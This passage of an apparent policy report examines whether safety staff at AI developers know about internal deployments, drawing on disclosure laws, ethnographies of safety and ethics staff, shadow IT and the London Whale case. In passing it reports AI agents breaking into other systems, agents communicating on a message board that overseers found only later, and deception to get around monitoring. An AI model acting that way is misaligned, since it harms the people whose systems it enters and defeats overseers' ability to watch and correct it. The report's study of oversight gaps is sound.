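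Members of a board committee or trust depend less on a project's managers than employees do, and they have more power to stop a release. But they are much further from the systems themselves and learn about a model from documents that its developers help to write, much as NASA's senior reviewers relied on its engineers. On-call staff, many levels below the board, advised letting OpenAI's June 27 evaluation continue. A committee can help in such a case mainly by setting rules in advance about what those staff must stop and whom they must tell.

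### Secret projects and the case for them

Developers restrict knowledge of some projects even among their own employees. In July 2025 the Financial Times described "information tenting" at OpenAI. People working on the model later released as o1, code-named Strawberry, had to check that colleagues were also in the project's "tent" before discussing it in shared parts of the office. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that his company shared each method for making training more efficient only with the people who needed it, so that few employees could leak all of them.

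There is a strong security case for limiting access to AI models. Anyone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organization RAND recommended giving fewer people access to them. The same reasoning applies to models that are themselves dangerous. Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, only a core research team can access a high-risk model. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the model behind the Hugging Face breach.

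This argument justifies restricting who can copy the weights and who knows how a model was trained. Safety staff usually don't need that access or knowledge, but they do need to know that the model is running, who is responsible for it and what it does. A developer could put a member of its safety team in every restricted project, or show the team the computing each project uses, with projects listed by code name. The team could still become an attractive target for spies, because it would know something about every project.

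Developers' concern about competitors can limit what outside evaluators publish. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose the redactions and publish its main conclusions.

A company can keep information from the public and still share it with staff. When Anthropic (2025) published a pilot risk report with some passages redacted, an internal review team, technical employees more broadly and METR could read the full text. Anthropic also included Model 2, its most capable model, which it had no plans to release, in a formal risk assessment. That counts against the prediction that safety staff learn least about the most secret projects. But Anthropic chose to disclose this example,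 and any project that its safety staff had never heard of would be missing from the report.

### What the law requires

Most of these disclosures began as voluntary, but a California law, SB 53, has required some of them since January 2026. It applies most fully to "large frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, follows California's text closely but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

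The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains how to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

| Rule | What it requires about internal use | Who receives it | How often | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A framework covering internal use; summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it | The public gets the framework; the state's Office of Emergency Services gets the summaries | Summaries every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | January 2026 |
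| New York's RAISE Act | A framework covering internal use | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services receives incident reports | Incidents within 72 hours of determining that one occurred | January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | A report on each model, including its use in developing or overseeing other models | The EU's AI Office | When the model goes on the market, then at least every six months for a provider's most capable models on sale, with some exceptions | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

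None of these rules requires a company to list its internal deployments or state what share of them it monitors. California's summaries are confidential and cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. A developer could comply even if its safety staff did not know how many smaller projects were running.

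California's duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Most of the law's categories require an injury, a death or harm on a catastrophic scale, so they do not cover the known break-ins of 2026. One category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behavior and only if the incident shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach qualified.

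SB 53's employee provisions are the part of the law most likely to help information move inside a company. Large developers must give staff who work on critical safety risks an anonymous way to report serious dangers. They must also send the person who made a report monthly updates and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly. This lets staff bypass an unhelpful manager. But quarterly sharing is far too slow when an agent is attacking someone today, and an infrastructure engineer who finds a strange message board may not count as protected staff.

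### Does the EU's law reach models that nobody sells?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall mainly on companies that place them "on the market". An internal-only model may never meet that condition. The act also exempts systems and models developed solely for scientific research, and research, testing and development before a product goes on the market, except testing in real-world conditions. An explanatory recital adds that the duties should not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

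The opposite argument starts from Article 55, which requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from the models' "development", sale or use. The word "development" would add little if the duties began only at release. The recital's conditions are also open to dispute. An internal agent that writes the code for a chatbot sold in Europe is arguably essential to the product, and an internal agent that breaks into another company's database plainly affects somebody's rights.

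The text seems to cover the development of a model later sold in Europe more clearly than the development of one that a San Francisco company only uses internally. If regulators read it that way, keeping a model internal would reduce the company's legal duties as well as its exposure to outsiders. Kwon and Casper identified this kind of uncertain scope as one of the main gaps in both European and American rules.

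The dispute continues, but in October the EU's AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information on subjects including how they monitor the use of their models, Bot Mutiny noted, citing Euronews.

### Whether reporting outward makes a company look inward

When Anthropic wrote its February Risk Report, which covered Claude Opus 4.6, it did not discover that an early version of the model had carried out a break-in a month earlier. Staff found the break-in only in August, while gathering files for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

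A company writing a risk assessment mostly argues from evidence it already has, while assembling records for an outsider can uncover evidence it had missed. One case can't establish this difference, especially since Anthropic was already searching for break-ins by August, but the case is consistent with it.

Outsiders can also challenge a weak argument after a company publishes it. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion. Such criticism may lead a company to collect better evidence for its next report, but it won't reveal an incident that neither the company nor its critics know about.

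Questions from politicians have so far been better at drawing out what a company already knows. Rep. Casar's office in the US Congress complained in a follow-up letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

California's law requires the less demanding kind of report. The developer summarizes "any assessment" of internal use and largely chooses what to assess. The deadline for reporting an incident runs from its discovery, which rewards the strategic ignorance that McGoey described. The requirement to follow a published framework discourages such ignorance, but only to the extent that the framework commits the company to looking for problems.

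Stix and colleagues proposed stronger rules, under which developers would extend their safety frameworks to internal deployment, set policies on who may use which system for what, and share some of this information with governments and other selected outsiders. METR also wants periodic outside assessments of each company's internal use, whether or not it has a model to release. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubted that auditors could do much yet, because companies don't make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could verify or disprove.

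Claims about coverage would be among the easier ones to standardize. A developer could report its total internal traffic by category, the share of each category that it records, the share that a person or model reviews, and the largest service it can't measure. If OpenAI had filed such a report in March, it would have listed the research workloads alongside the 99.9% figure. The report could also list the deployments that staff discovered while preparing it, which would show whether the exercise had prompted anyone to look.

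Publishing all of this could show a spy, or a model trained on public text, where the monitors are absent. Developers could instead send the details to a regulator in confidence and publish only the totals. SB 53 already provides a confidential channel for summaries of internal risk, so California would need to change what companies put in them rather than build a new system. Federal law could require such reports before California does, since Anthropic's breaches prompted a White House reporting mandate, as Curi and colleagues described. Federal law could also override the state rules. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, did not think it clearly better than passing no bill.

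## Field studies of safety and ethics staff at work

Developers' disclosures show which committees a company has and roughly how much it monitors, but they reveal little about what its safety staff learn in an ordinary week. Finding that out requires watching them work, or at least interviewing them. The most thorough study of this kind took place in university laboratories, where the hazards were chemicals, radioactive materials and blood.

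### Safety coordinators in university laboratories

In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent five days inspecting a research university with more than 500 laboratories. The university had no record of spills or leaks, but the inspectors listed more than 3,000 violations, all but one of them minor. Their main complaint was that practices varied from lab to lab and that they could not tell who was responsible for what. The university agreed to build a safety management system. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) reports what a team of ethnographers saw from 2001 to 2007 at the university, which it calls Eastern University.

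Before the new system, central specialists in radiation, biosafety and other hazards advised the labs directly. The new system limited the specialists' direct contact with the labs and gave the daily work to coordinators, usually one per department. Coordinators knew laboratories but were not experts on the hazards. They reported to department chairs, inspected the labs twice a year and tried to persuade researchers to fix what was wrong.

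The official paperwork was not much help to them. One checklist item was whether chemicals were "stored appropriately when not in use," but the checklist did not define appropriate storage or how long a chemical had to go unused before it counted as "not in use."

The coordinators learned much more by following up on a researcher's question about what could go down the drain. In the labs, they saw people soak blood in bleach for between one and 30 minutes before pouring it away. Some scientists also poured chemicals into small sinks inside their fume hoods (ventilated work cabinets) because they believed equipment in the basement would purify the waste. One coordinator used a contact in the facilities department to find out where the pipes went.

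One old building had once had a treatment system, and several buildings from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips that neutralized acid. Renovations had since removed some tanks and disconnected some buildings. But scientists who moved to new labs had kept the habit and taught it to younger colleagues, so a practice that met the rules in one building had spread to others where nothing treated the waste.

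The specialists knew about the drains and accounted for them when advising each lab, but they had not explained their reasons. A routine inspection would probably have missed the problem too, since a sink connected to a tank looks much like one that isn't. The coordinators found the problem because they could watch people pour, ask them why, and compare the answers at a weekly meeting with coordinators from other departments. The meeting was probably as important as being close to the work, because a coordinator who knew only one department would have seen only that department's habits.

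The same thing could easily happen with AI agents. One team might switch off a safeguard because its test environment has no internet access. Another team might then copy the settings file into an environment with internet access, and the two files would look identical.

In the end, the coordinators got a sticker put up above sinks across the university. It listed 11 categories of substances that people could pour away, and everything else had to go into bottles for collection.

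Huising and Silbey thought this kind of work needed at least outside inspectors who might return, managers who left the coordinators alone, and spare time. The coordinators' job description listed only three scheduled duties, which left them time to look into the plumbing. An AI company that gives its safety engineers full queues of reviews would leave them no spare time.

Senior administrators noticed that some coordinators were very good but attributed this to individual talent, and never saw how much the group depended on collaboration. A manager could have canceled the weekly meeting to save time without realizing what would be lost.

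In the seventh year, the EPA was satisfied that the university could now learn of violations and respond to them, and released it from the agreement. The release is decent evidence that visibility improved, but it comes from one well-funded and unusually committed university, and the ethnographers did not count hazards before and after the change.

### What people show an inspector

In *Governing Inside the Organization*, Gray and Silbey (2014) combined the university research with Garry Gray's five months of work on the production line of a Canadian factory that made steel and car parts, and his interviews with 158 truck drivers at three American truck stops. Across these settings, people saw regulators, including their employers' own safety staff, as a threat, an ally or an obstacle.

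People with little authority, who rarely met a regulator, mostly saw regulators as a threat. Gray once arrived at the factory to find clean floors, guards on all the machines and everyone in protective equipment. By the next day the guards were off and the oil was back on the floor. Co-workers explained that the changes had been for a tour. Management had made one co-worker fill out forms confirming safety training that never took place. At the university, lab workers sometimes cleaned up in such a rush before an inspection that they mixed incompatible chemicals, causing noxious fumes or small explosions.

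Experts with a lot of freedom and little contact with regulators tended to see them as an obstacle. Professors complained that rules written for factories made no sense for substances they had just created. They left the paperwork to students and staff, and avoided calling the safety office until there was an accident. Senior researchers at an AI developer have much in common with these professors, including a reasonable belief that they understand the new system better than the people checking it.

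Regular contact seemed to be why some people saw the EPA's lawyers as allies. The university's compliance managers met the lawyers more often than they had to and asked for advice on unfinished plans. The university's attorney rarely spoke to the EPA's lawyers outside formal meetings and treated them as opponents to the end.

If this pattern holds at AI companies, a safety team that appears only for reviews will see work that has been prepared for its visit. Gray and Silbey hypothesized a link between people's attitudes and their compliance but did not test it. The cause could also run the other way, since people with nothing to hide may be more willing to meet the inspector often.

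### Ethics staff at technology companies

There is less research inside technology companies. Most of it is about staff who worked on "responsible AI" or AI ethics and dealt with problems such as biased models, and it dates from before companies widely used AI agents.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations, mostly in the United States, in late 2019. Fourteen worked on their projects alone, and 11 volunteered for the work outside their official jobs. In several cases, a company relied on unpaid volunteers to notice possible bias in models already on their way to deployment, and created a full-time team only after the volunteers had investigated it.

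News of problems spread mainly through personal relationships. One data scientist who volunteered with a responsible AI team had seen ethical concerns but found it hard to get managers and the team to talk to each other, because people "weren't open for scrutinization".

Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and workshops in 2022. They describe decoupling, in which companies had ethics programs but seldom gave the staff authority to delay a launch or insist on a review. Ethics staff therefore relied on persuasion. One staff member found out who had the most influence on each product team and made sure that person was in the room. Another avoided the words "ethics" and "fairness" and offered to help make a better product.

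Persuasion worked at times, but it probably gave ethics staff a distorted view of their companies. They worked closely with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that did not, so they probably knew least about the projects that most needed attention. Many teams also came to them only after training a model, just before launching it.

Ali and colleagues also contacted ten product managers at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of an AI ethics team at their company. With so few replies, the true share of product managers who had heard of such a team could have been anywhere from under 1% to over 60%, even if the six had been chosen at random.

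A director at another large company, which academics had repeatedly criticized for racial bias in its algorithms, told the interviewers he had never needed to consult its fairness team. He also said that small teams could not possibly keep auditing every product. He was right about that, which is a good argument for a required screening step that sorts projects before any expert looks at them. A few interviewees worked at companies that did this through a mandatory impact assessment at the start of each project, after which sensitive uses went to a committee for approval. Most of these interviewees liked the arrangement and thought it caught problems that would otherwise have been missed.

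Engineers often know about a problem before any ethics team does. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues collected 115 survey responses from software engineers in the summer of 2022 and interviewed 21 of them. Concerns were harder to resolve the more they challenged what the organization was trying to do. One engineer's report of a possible error in safety simulations for construction cranes led to a big investigation, at a time when crane accidents were in the news. Another engineer worked for a payday lender and objected to the business itself, which was "not really a concern you can raise".

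Engineers' power also depended on their finances, their immigration status and their employer's culture and incentives. A safety team that waits for engineers to come forward should therefore expect to hear about many bugs but few projects that should be stopped.

Widder and colleagues recruited people who already had concerns, so their results don't measure how common such concerns are. IT Brew's *what to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that in a separate 2024 survey of 421 developers, over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company. Such regret covers much more than safety, but it suggests that many engineers know things about their projects that a safety team might want to hear.

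### Central, embedded and mixed teams

An organization can put its safety staff in a central team, embed them in product or research teams, or mix the two. In a mixed arrangement, staff are based with the projects but also belong to an organization-wide group. Eastern University's coordinators come closest to this, although Huising and Silbey don't use the term "mixed". None of these studies set out to compare the three arrangements, so this table is partly inference.

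| | Central team | Embedded staff | Mixed arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| What staff see | Whatever teams report or systems record, across the whole organization | Daily work, early plans and workarounds, but mostly in one team | Daily work, plus patterns across teams if members compare notes |
| Independence | Usually the greatest, if the team has its own budget and authority | Usually the least, because the project's managers judge their work | Depends on who controls pay and promotion |
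| Effect of a reorganization | One decision can close the team, and contacts inside projects are lost | Staff may get new duties, and nobody else may know the project's history | Colleagues elsewhere keep some of the knowledge, if the group survives |

Embedding safety staff seems to help them see more. The drains are the best example. Ethics staff who joined a project early also had more chance to change it.

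Embedded staff are often thought to risk adopting the views of the team around them, and the team may also influence their work without changing their views. Rakova and colleagues found that people embedded in product teams often had to describe their work using the team's measures, such as clicks or new users. Someone whose performance review depends on user growth has less reason to spend a week investigating something that might slow that growth. Gray and Silbey also warned that the close relationships that help people cooperate with a regulator can lead to the regulator's capture, though they saw only good results themselves.

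Eastern's coordinators had not simply adopted the labs' outlook, since their sticker required stricter practices than many labs followed. They also argued openly with the heads of the central safety office, but their departments backed them in those arguments, and they were careful and deferential with the researchers. Telling a professor to put waste in a bottle is also a fairly small demand. The study offers little evidence about whether a coordinator would have tried to stop a major experiment against the department chair's wishes.

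Safety staff therefore seem to learn more when they work closely with the teams they oversee, but they may be less willing to report what they learn if they depend on those teams. Vaughan's work on NASA suggested that dependent safety units would see less, whereas the fieldwork suggests that they may see more but report less of what they see.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 serious problems arise in a year. Embedded staff notice 80 of them but escalate only half, so 40 reach someone who can act. A central team notices only 40 but escalates 90% of them, or 36, which is almost the same number. If the embedded staff stayed embedded but depended on the central team for promotion, as Wilensky's factory accountants did, they might notice 80 and escalate 90%, or 72.

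This assumes that project teams would be just as open with someone whose career lies elsewhere. If they became guarded and the embedded staff noticed only 50 problems, 45 would reach someone who could act, and most of the advantage would be gone. None of these studies measured how much openness a company would lose this way, which is probably the most important thing to find out before choosing an arrangement.

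The mixed arrangement still seems best for an AI developer, provided that its members meet. At OpenAI, one group saw agents using a message board in May 2026, and another traced an alert to the same board in June. The groups could have connected these findings at a weekly meeting like the one at Eastern. Secret projects make this harder, because someone embedded in one may not be allowed to describe it to the other members.

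Better placement would not give safety staff the power to stop anything. At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held after their interviews, several groups of participants wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have that power. They wanted it to hold regardless of other considerations.

### What a reorganization does

Technology companies often reorganize their teams, partly in the hope of developing products faster. One of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed had three bosses during a three-month internship and could not find out what the team had already tried. Ethics staff who relied on personal relationships had to rebuild them after each reorganization.

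Frequent changes of manager also make it hard to know who owns a deployment. If a company updates its register every quarter, a team like the intern's could change managers twice between updates. A required gateway should be more reliable, because a form for requesting computing power works the same way whoever is in charge.

Companies sometimes eliminate the safety or ethics team itself. The newsletter Platformer reported in March 2023 that a central AI ethics team at Microsoft had shrunk from about 30 people in 2020 to seven after a reorganization in October 2022, and that Microsoft then laid off the remaining members. The company kept a separate Office of Responsible AI, which sets its rules.

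A company that breaks up a central team can also move its members into product or research teams. They might then see more AI deployments, if they kept their old duties and stayed in touch with each other. Otherwise, the company would lose its central view of deployments and gain little in return.

In 2023 OpenAI set up a central "Superalignment" team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and publicly promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned, and said it would integrate the work into its other research. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Despite the public promise, the team had depended on other people to deliver its resources.

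### The missing studies of frontier developers

No published fieldwork appears to cover the daily work of safety staff at companies that build the most advanced models. The closest recent study is *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), for which Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven of the researchers worked or had worked at such companies.

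Their questions were mainly about the future. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 expected systems with advanced coding or research abilities to be increasingly reserved for internal use. The results section has a lower figure for a similar question, where half of the 20 people who answered clearly expected companies to keep such models internal. Neither figure shows whether a company's safety staff would know what those models were doing.

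Getting access to staff is a large part of the difficulty. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get 25 interviews. Many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four participants refused to be recorded. One of the four researchers worked at Google. People who agree to talk under these conditions may be unusually unhappy with their employer or unusually secure in their jobs, and it is hard to tell which.

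Interviews also can't reveal what the interviewee never found out. An ethics specialist can describe projects whose teams ignored her advice, but not projects she never heard of. The ethnographers at Eastern spent years in both the labs and the safety meetings, so they could compare what safety staff believed with what people were doing. A similar study at an AI developer would need someone who could attend the safety team's meetings and see every job running on the company's machines.

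## The record of shadow IT, from personal computers to cloud services

Employees were using technology that their employers' specialists knew little about long before AI. Researchers have studied this practice, known as shadow IT among other names, for more than 40 years, often with better access than anyone has had to the daily work of safety staff at AI developers. The word "shadow" can mislead, because IT departments knew about some of these systems but disapproved of them. In other cases they knew that employees were using a system but had little idea what for.

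### Terminals and personal computers

Around 1980, a department that wanted a new program usually had to ask the company's central data processing staff and wait its turn. *The Management of End User Computing* (Rockart and Flannery, 1981) describes a large technology company, given the name APEX, where employees could instead share time on a central computer through terminals and run programs that they or their colleagues had written. More than 3,000 people were doing so, and their work accounted for a quarter of the company's spending on running its computers.

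The roughly 30 users in the study all cited the central staff's slowness as a major reason. One programmer said that a customer would wait at least eight months before the central staff started on a request. The company also tightly limited the number of its official programmers, but departments could hire or train their own. The organization chart listed these people as "financial analysts" or "market researchers", though several estimated that they spent over 80% of their time writing code.

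APEX ran the central computer, so it could measure how much time people used, but it knew much less about what their programs did. One employee maintained an undocumented model that turned the company's annual plan into sales targets. If it had failed, the sales staff would not have had the targets their bonuses depended on. APEX's documentation standards applied only to systems that were "critical to the business", and users, who decided for themselves whether their systems qualified, rarely decided that they did. Some called their work a prototype, which one member of the support staff described as cover for "a quick and dirty system that ends up lasting years".

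The growth came to management's attention because departments across the company were exceeding their budgets. That was one reason APEX let the researchers in.

With personal computers, organizations lost even the central metering of computer use. A department could buy one from its own budget, and spreadsheet programs such as VisiCalc let people build financial models without learning to program. Sisson, in *Managing Microcomputers and End-User Computing*, quoted a Bank of America official who wondered how all the bank's loan officers were making decisions with their PCs and spreadsheets. The United States then had 2.4 million microcomputers and 300,000 data processing professionals. Programs on a microcomputer could be as inaccessible to colleagues as notes on paper, and some organizations treated them that way, so when an employee left, the successor had to start again.

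Companies responded with a mixture of help and control. Some opened "information centers", whose staff sat beside employees and helped them use the computer but wrote no programs for them (EDP Analyzer, 1981). Benson (1983) interviewed 67 users and 19 computing professionals in St. Louis for *A Field Study of End User Computing* and found IT departments trying to write policies to control the growth of end-user computing. *Successful Implementation of End-User Computing* found that stricter control was also common at ten large firms, and warned that it could leave users less satisfied. Rockart and Flannery feared a repeat of an earlier crackdown on central computing, when alarmed executives had canceled worthwhile projects along with wasteful ones.

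### A departmental system that everyone knew about

By the 1990s, departments were building whole systems of their own. Many university departments kept duplicate accounts because the central software was old and poor at analysis. According to EDUCAUSE, an association for IT in higher education, the duplicates met local needs but often created extra work and inconsistent data.

Behrens (2009), in *Shadow Systems*, studied a more ambitious example, a web-based teaching system called Webfuse that an academic at Central Queensland University in Australia created in 1996. One of its most popular features uploaded students' final grades to the university's central system. Without it, staff had to check long reports line by line for failed uploads, and a single course could have 2,000 results.

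A faculty could build Webfuse because it had its own developers and managers willing to support them. The IT division knew about the system and called it "feral", but a manager there admitted that the division would probably never have built it. The division's development process was slow, its priorities were already set, and the academics' needs were "not even on the priority radar".

In August 2003, senior managers heard that Webfuse was showing inaccurate information and ordered parts of it shut down at once. Its developers complied, although many staff relied on those parts every day. After senior academics protested, it turned out that the person who passed on the report had misunderstood, and the managers reversed the order. They knew that the system existed, who ran it and how to stop it, but they knew too little about what it did to judge the report.

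The university later moved Webfuse and its developers into the IT division, which assigned some of them to other projects. Users complained that their requests now disappeared. The transfer nominally solved the shadow IT problem, but it also gave the faculty's staff a good reason not to tell anyone about the next system they built.

### Cloud services

Cloud services, which run on the supplier's machines and reach the user over the internet, let employees bypass the IT department without any developers. An employee could sign up in minutes and put a small monthly fee on a company card, or use a free version. Renting also avoided a large initial payment that might have required approval. Because there was nothing to install and no server to maintain, the IT department had few chances to find out.

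The IT department could still count the cloud services in use. In 2015 the networking company Cisco reported that IT departments thought their organizations used 51 cloud services on average, while its analysis of network traffic found 730. Even a much smaller gap would have been embarrassing, though Cisco sold this kind of analysis and so had an interest in a large number. The count also gives a website that one person tried once the same weight as one that holds the customer database.

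Companies discovered other cases through expense claims, or when someone asked the help desk to fix an unfamiliar product. Many then bought software to detect and block cloud services, and offered approved versions of the most popular ones.

### Why people go around the IT department

The best evidence on what causes shadow IT comes from *On the Emergence of Shadow IT* (Zimmermann and Rentrop, 2014), which combined interviews with case studies. The researchers first interviewed 17 people at large companies, ten of them from IT departments, and collected 39 examples. In 34 of these, the official IT service fitted the business badly, and in all 34 cases, people also expected that asking the IT department would be slow or troublesome. A wish to keep or gain control was a decisive factor in 11 examples, and personal habit or attachment to a tool in nine. Some examples had several causes.

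Most of the interviewees worked in IT, which makes it less likely that they put too much of the blame on the IT department. That bias would otherwise be a concern, because people who have broken a rule tend to blame whoever made breaking it necessary.

The researchers then spent three to four months at each of three companies. They told staff they were surveying the company's IT architecture and did not mention shadow IT, because they thought people would not admit to it.

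| Company | Employees | Shadow systems found | Share of all IT systems in the processes studied | Fit between IT and the business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer | 1,300 | 6 | 15% | Good |
| Engineering firm | 47,500 | 52 | 57% | Poor, after long separation |
| Electronics firm | 5,500 | 41 | 66% | Poor, after fast growth |

What staff described in interviews rarely matched the companies' internal documents, but it matched scans of installed software and help desk records better. The shares are rough because they count a small spreadsheet the same as a company-wide system, and the researchers thought they might have missed some systems. The insurer had both a helpful IT department and the most stable processes, so with only three companies it is hard to separate the effects of the two.

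Zimmermann and Rentrop explain the pattern as a choice between making something and buying it. Suppose a department could build a tool itself for $8,000. The IT department would charge $5,000, but the manager expects to spend another $6,000 worth of staff time on explaining the request, negotiating and waiting. The official route therefore costs $11,000, so the department builds its own. If the IT department cut that staff time to $2,000 worth, the official route would cost $7,000 and the manager would probably take it. For a tool that would cost the department $40,000 to build, the manager would go to IT anyway or do without, as happened in the case studies when needs were complex. The decision depends on what the manager expects, so one bad experience can lead people to avoid the IT department for years.

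Most of the causes are therefore structural. Central backlogs and slow approvals discourage people from requesting tools, and limits on central staff lengthen the backlogs. Local budgets let people buy tools themselves instead of waiting. When there is no approved alternative, unapproved tools are their only option.

Individual causes matter too. Haag (2016), in *Shadow IT*, criticized earlier research for always taking the organization's point of view and studied individual users instead. Klotz, Kopper and colleagues (2019), in *Causing factors, outcomes, and governance of Shadow IT and business-managed IT*, reviewed 107 publications and highlighted a finding by Haag and others that people who used shadow systems rated the official system just as useful as people who didn't use them did, so improving the official system might make little difference. This conflicts with the structural account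 less than it seems to, because a person can think well of the official system but not want to wait eight months for an addition to it.

Many people also break the rules without knowing it. In one study that Klotz and colleagues cite, 80% of the employees who violated IT standards did not know they were doing so. In another, four of the nine organizations had no policy that would have covered shadow IT.

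Their review can't show which causes are most common, because its figures only count what researchers wrote about. Of the publications, 41% discussed shortcomings of official systems and 30% discussed employees' motivation or the example of their peers. Only 16 of the 107 publications used a mainly quantitative design, and 22 had no empirical data.

### The argument from innovation

Some researchers think organizations should worry less about shadow IT and learn more from it. The people closest to a job often know best what it needs, and a central office that ranks every request will leave many useful ones at the bottom. The IT manager's admission makes Webfuse good evidence for this. Klotz and colleagues mention another case where employees built a web platform that combined technical drawings, scheduling and cost calculations for a company's sales staff and engineers.

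But the benefit doesn't have to depend on secrecy. Sisson, an enthusiast for letting employees innovate, described a cost analyst at a steel company that reported profits only by product line, with one line making up 60% of its business. The analyst worked openly, and within days of getting a terminal and the right data from the company, had calculated the profit on individual products and explained monthly swings that had puzzled everyone.

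The people who gain from a tool may also be poor judges of its risks. In one study in the review, all ten IT managers mentioned security threats, but only four of ten business managers were concerned about them. The review also found that shadow IT had delivered the expected economic benefits in only a few cases.

The innovation argument is much stronger against requiring people to ask permission than against requiring them to tell somebody. Webfuse would probably not have survived a central approval process in 1996, but its creator could have met a notification rule by emailing the IT division and continuing without waiting for an answer. People doubt that such a rule would stay that harmless, though, and what later happened to Webfuse suggests their doubt is reasonable.

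### The London Whale

An approved system can be as poorly understood as a secret one. In early 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office made an enormous bet on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to default. They worked for the Chief Investment Office, which managed $350 billion of the bank's excess deposits. The bet lost at least $6.2 billion that year, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), which drew on nearly 90,000 documents. The press called the trader responsible the London Whale because of the size of the trades.

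The bank set a limit on the office's value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose on a bad day. In January the office exceeded its limit. The bank raised the limit temporarily and, at the end of the month, approved a new model for calculating value at risk. The new model halved the office's measured risk, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the office then used the model to take on more risk.

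The person who developed the model also operated it and reported to a trader. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a digest of the Senate report, adds that this person had never created such a model before. The model ran on a series of Excel spreadsheets, and someone had to copy data from one to the next by hand. The bank's own report on the losses, quoted in Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error*, includes an email in which the trader told the developer to "keep the pressure on" the bank's model reviewers. The bank's report found some evidence that the reviewers sped up their review as a result.

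The reviewers did notice the manual copying. *The Importance of Excel* (2013) recounts that they approved the model anyway but said the bank should automate the process. When they looked again after the losses, the bank had still not automated it, and they found further errors.

The worst was in a formula for the relative change in quantities such as the estimated rate at which borrowers default. For an old rate *o* and a new rate *n*, the developer meant to divide the change by the average of the two:

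(*n* − *o*) ÷ ((*n* + *o*) ÷ 2)

The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

(*n* − *o*) ÷ (*n* + *o*)

The second result is always half the first. If a default rate rose from 2% to 3%, the correct formula would give a change of 40% and the spreadsheet would give 20%. Markets therefore looked about half as volatile as they were, which lowered the value at risk. The error may not explain the whole drop, because the new model also used a different method.

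Naked Capitalism's *JP Morgan Loss Bomb Confirms That It's Time to Kill VaR* (2012) noted that in May the bank went back to an older model and restated the office's value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million. The trades were the same, so the increase came from the change of model.

JPMorgan's risk staff could have completed a register entry for this model, including its owner, purpose and approval date, but they could not see how it ran from day to day. They had approved it on the understanding that the bank would automate the calculations, and no one appears to have checked that it had done so before the losses mounted.

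Better knowledge of the spreadsheets might not have prevented the losses. In February, another of the bank's risk measures projected that the trades could lose $6.3 billion, very close to the eventual figure. A senior risk manager dismissed it as "garbage", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors Ignored Risks*. The office also ignored repeated breaches of other limits. Senator Carl Levin, who led the inquiry, said the operation "hid losses, dodged oversight and misinformed the public" (Los Angeles Times, 2013).

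The bank's risk staff were badly placed to resist. The trade magazine CFO, citing the bank's own findings, reported that some did not feel independent enough to challenge the office, that its risk committee seldom met, and that its new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up their positions. JPMorgan Chase had already conceded in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that escalation in the first quarter was poor. A correct formula would at least have kept the measured risk high, so somebody would probably have had to keep approving exceptions or order the traders to sell.

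The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate any new model that substantially lowers a bank's measured risk. An AI safety team could easily do the same whenever an update to its monitoring software sharply reduces the number of alerts.

### Bans, detection, amnesties and local ownership

Klotz and colleagues concluded that a complete ban on shadow IT is unreasonable for most organizations because it would deprive them of useful tools and discourage staff. They said a ban may make sense for critical processes or in heavily regulated businesses. A ban does little to stop people who don't know they are breaking a rule. It also gives everyone else a reason to hide what they use, so the register may look cleaner while the IT department knows less. A technical block avoids some of these problems, as long as people can't get the same service on a personal phone.

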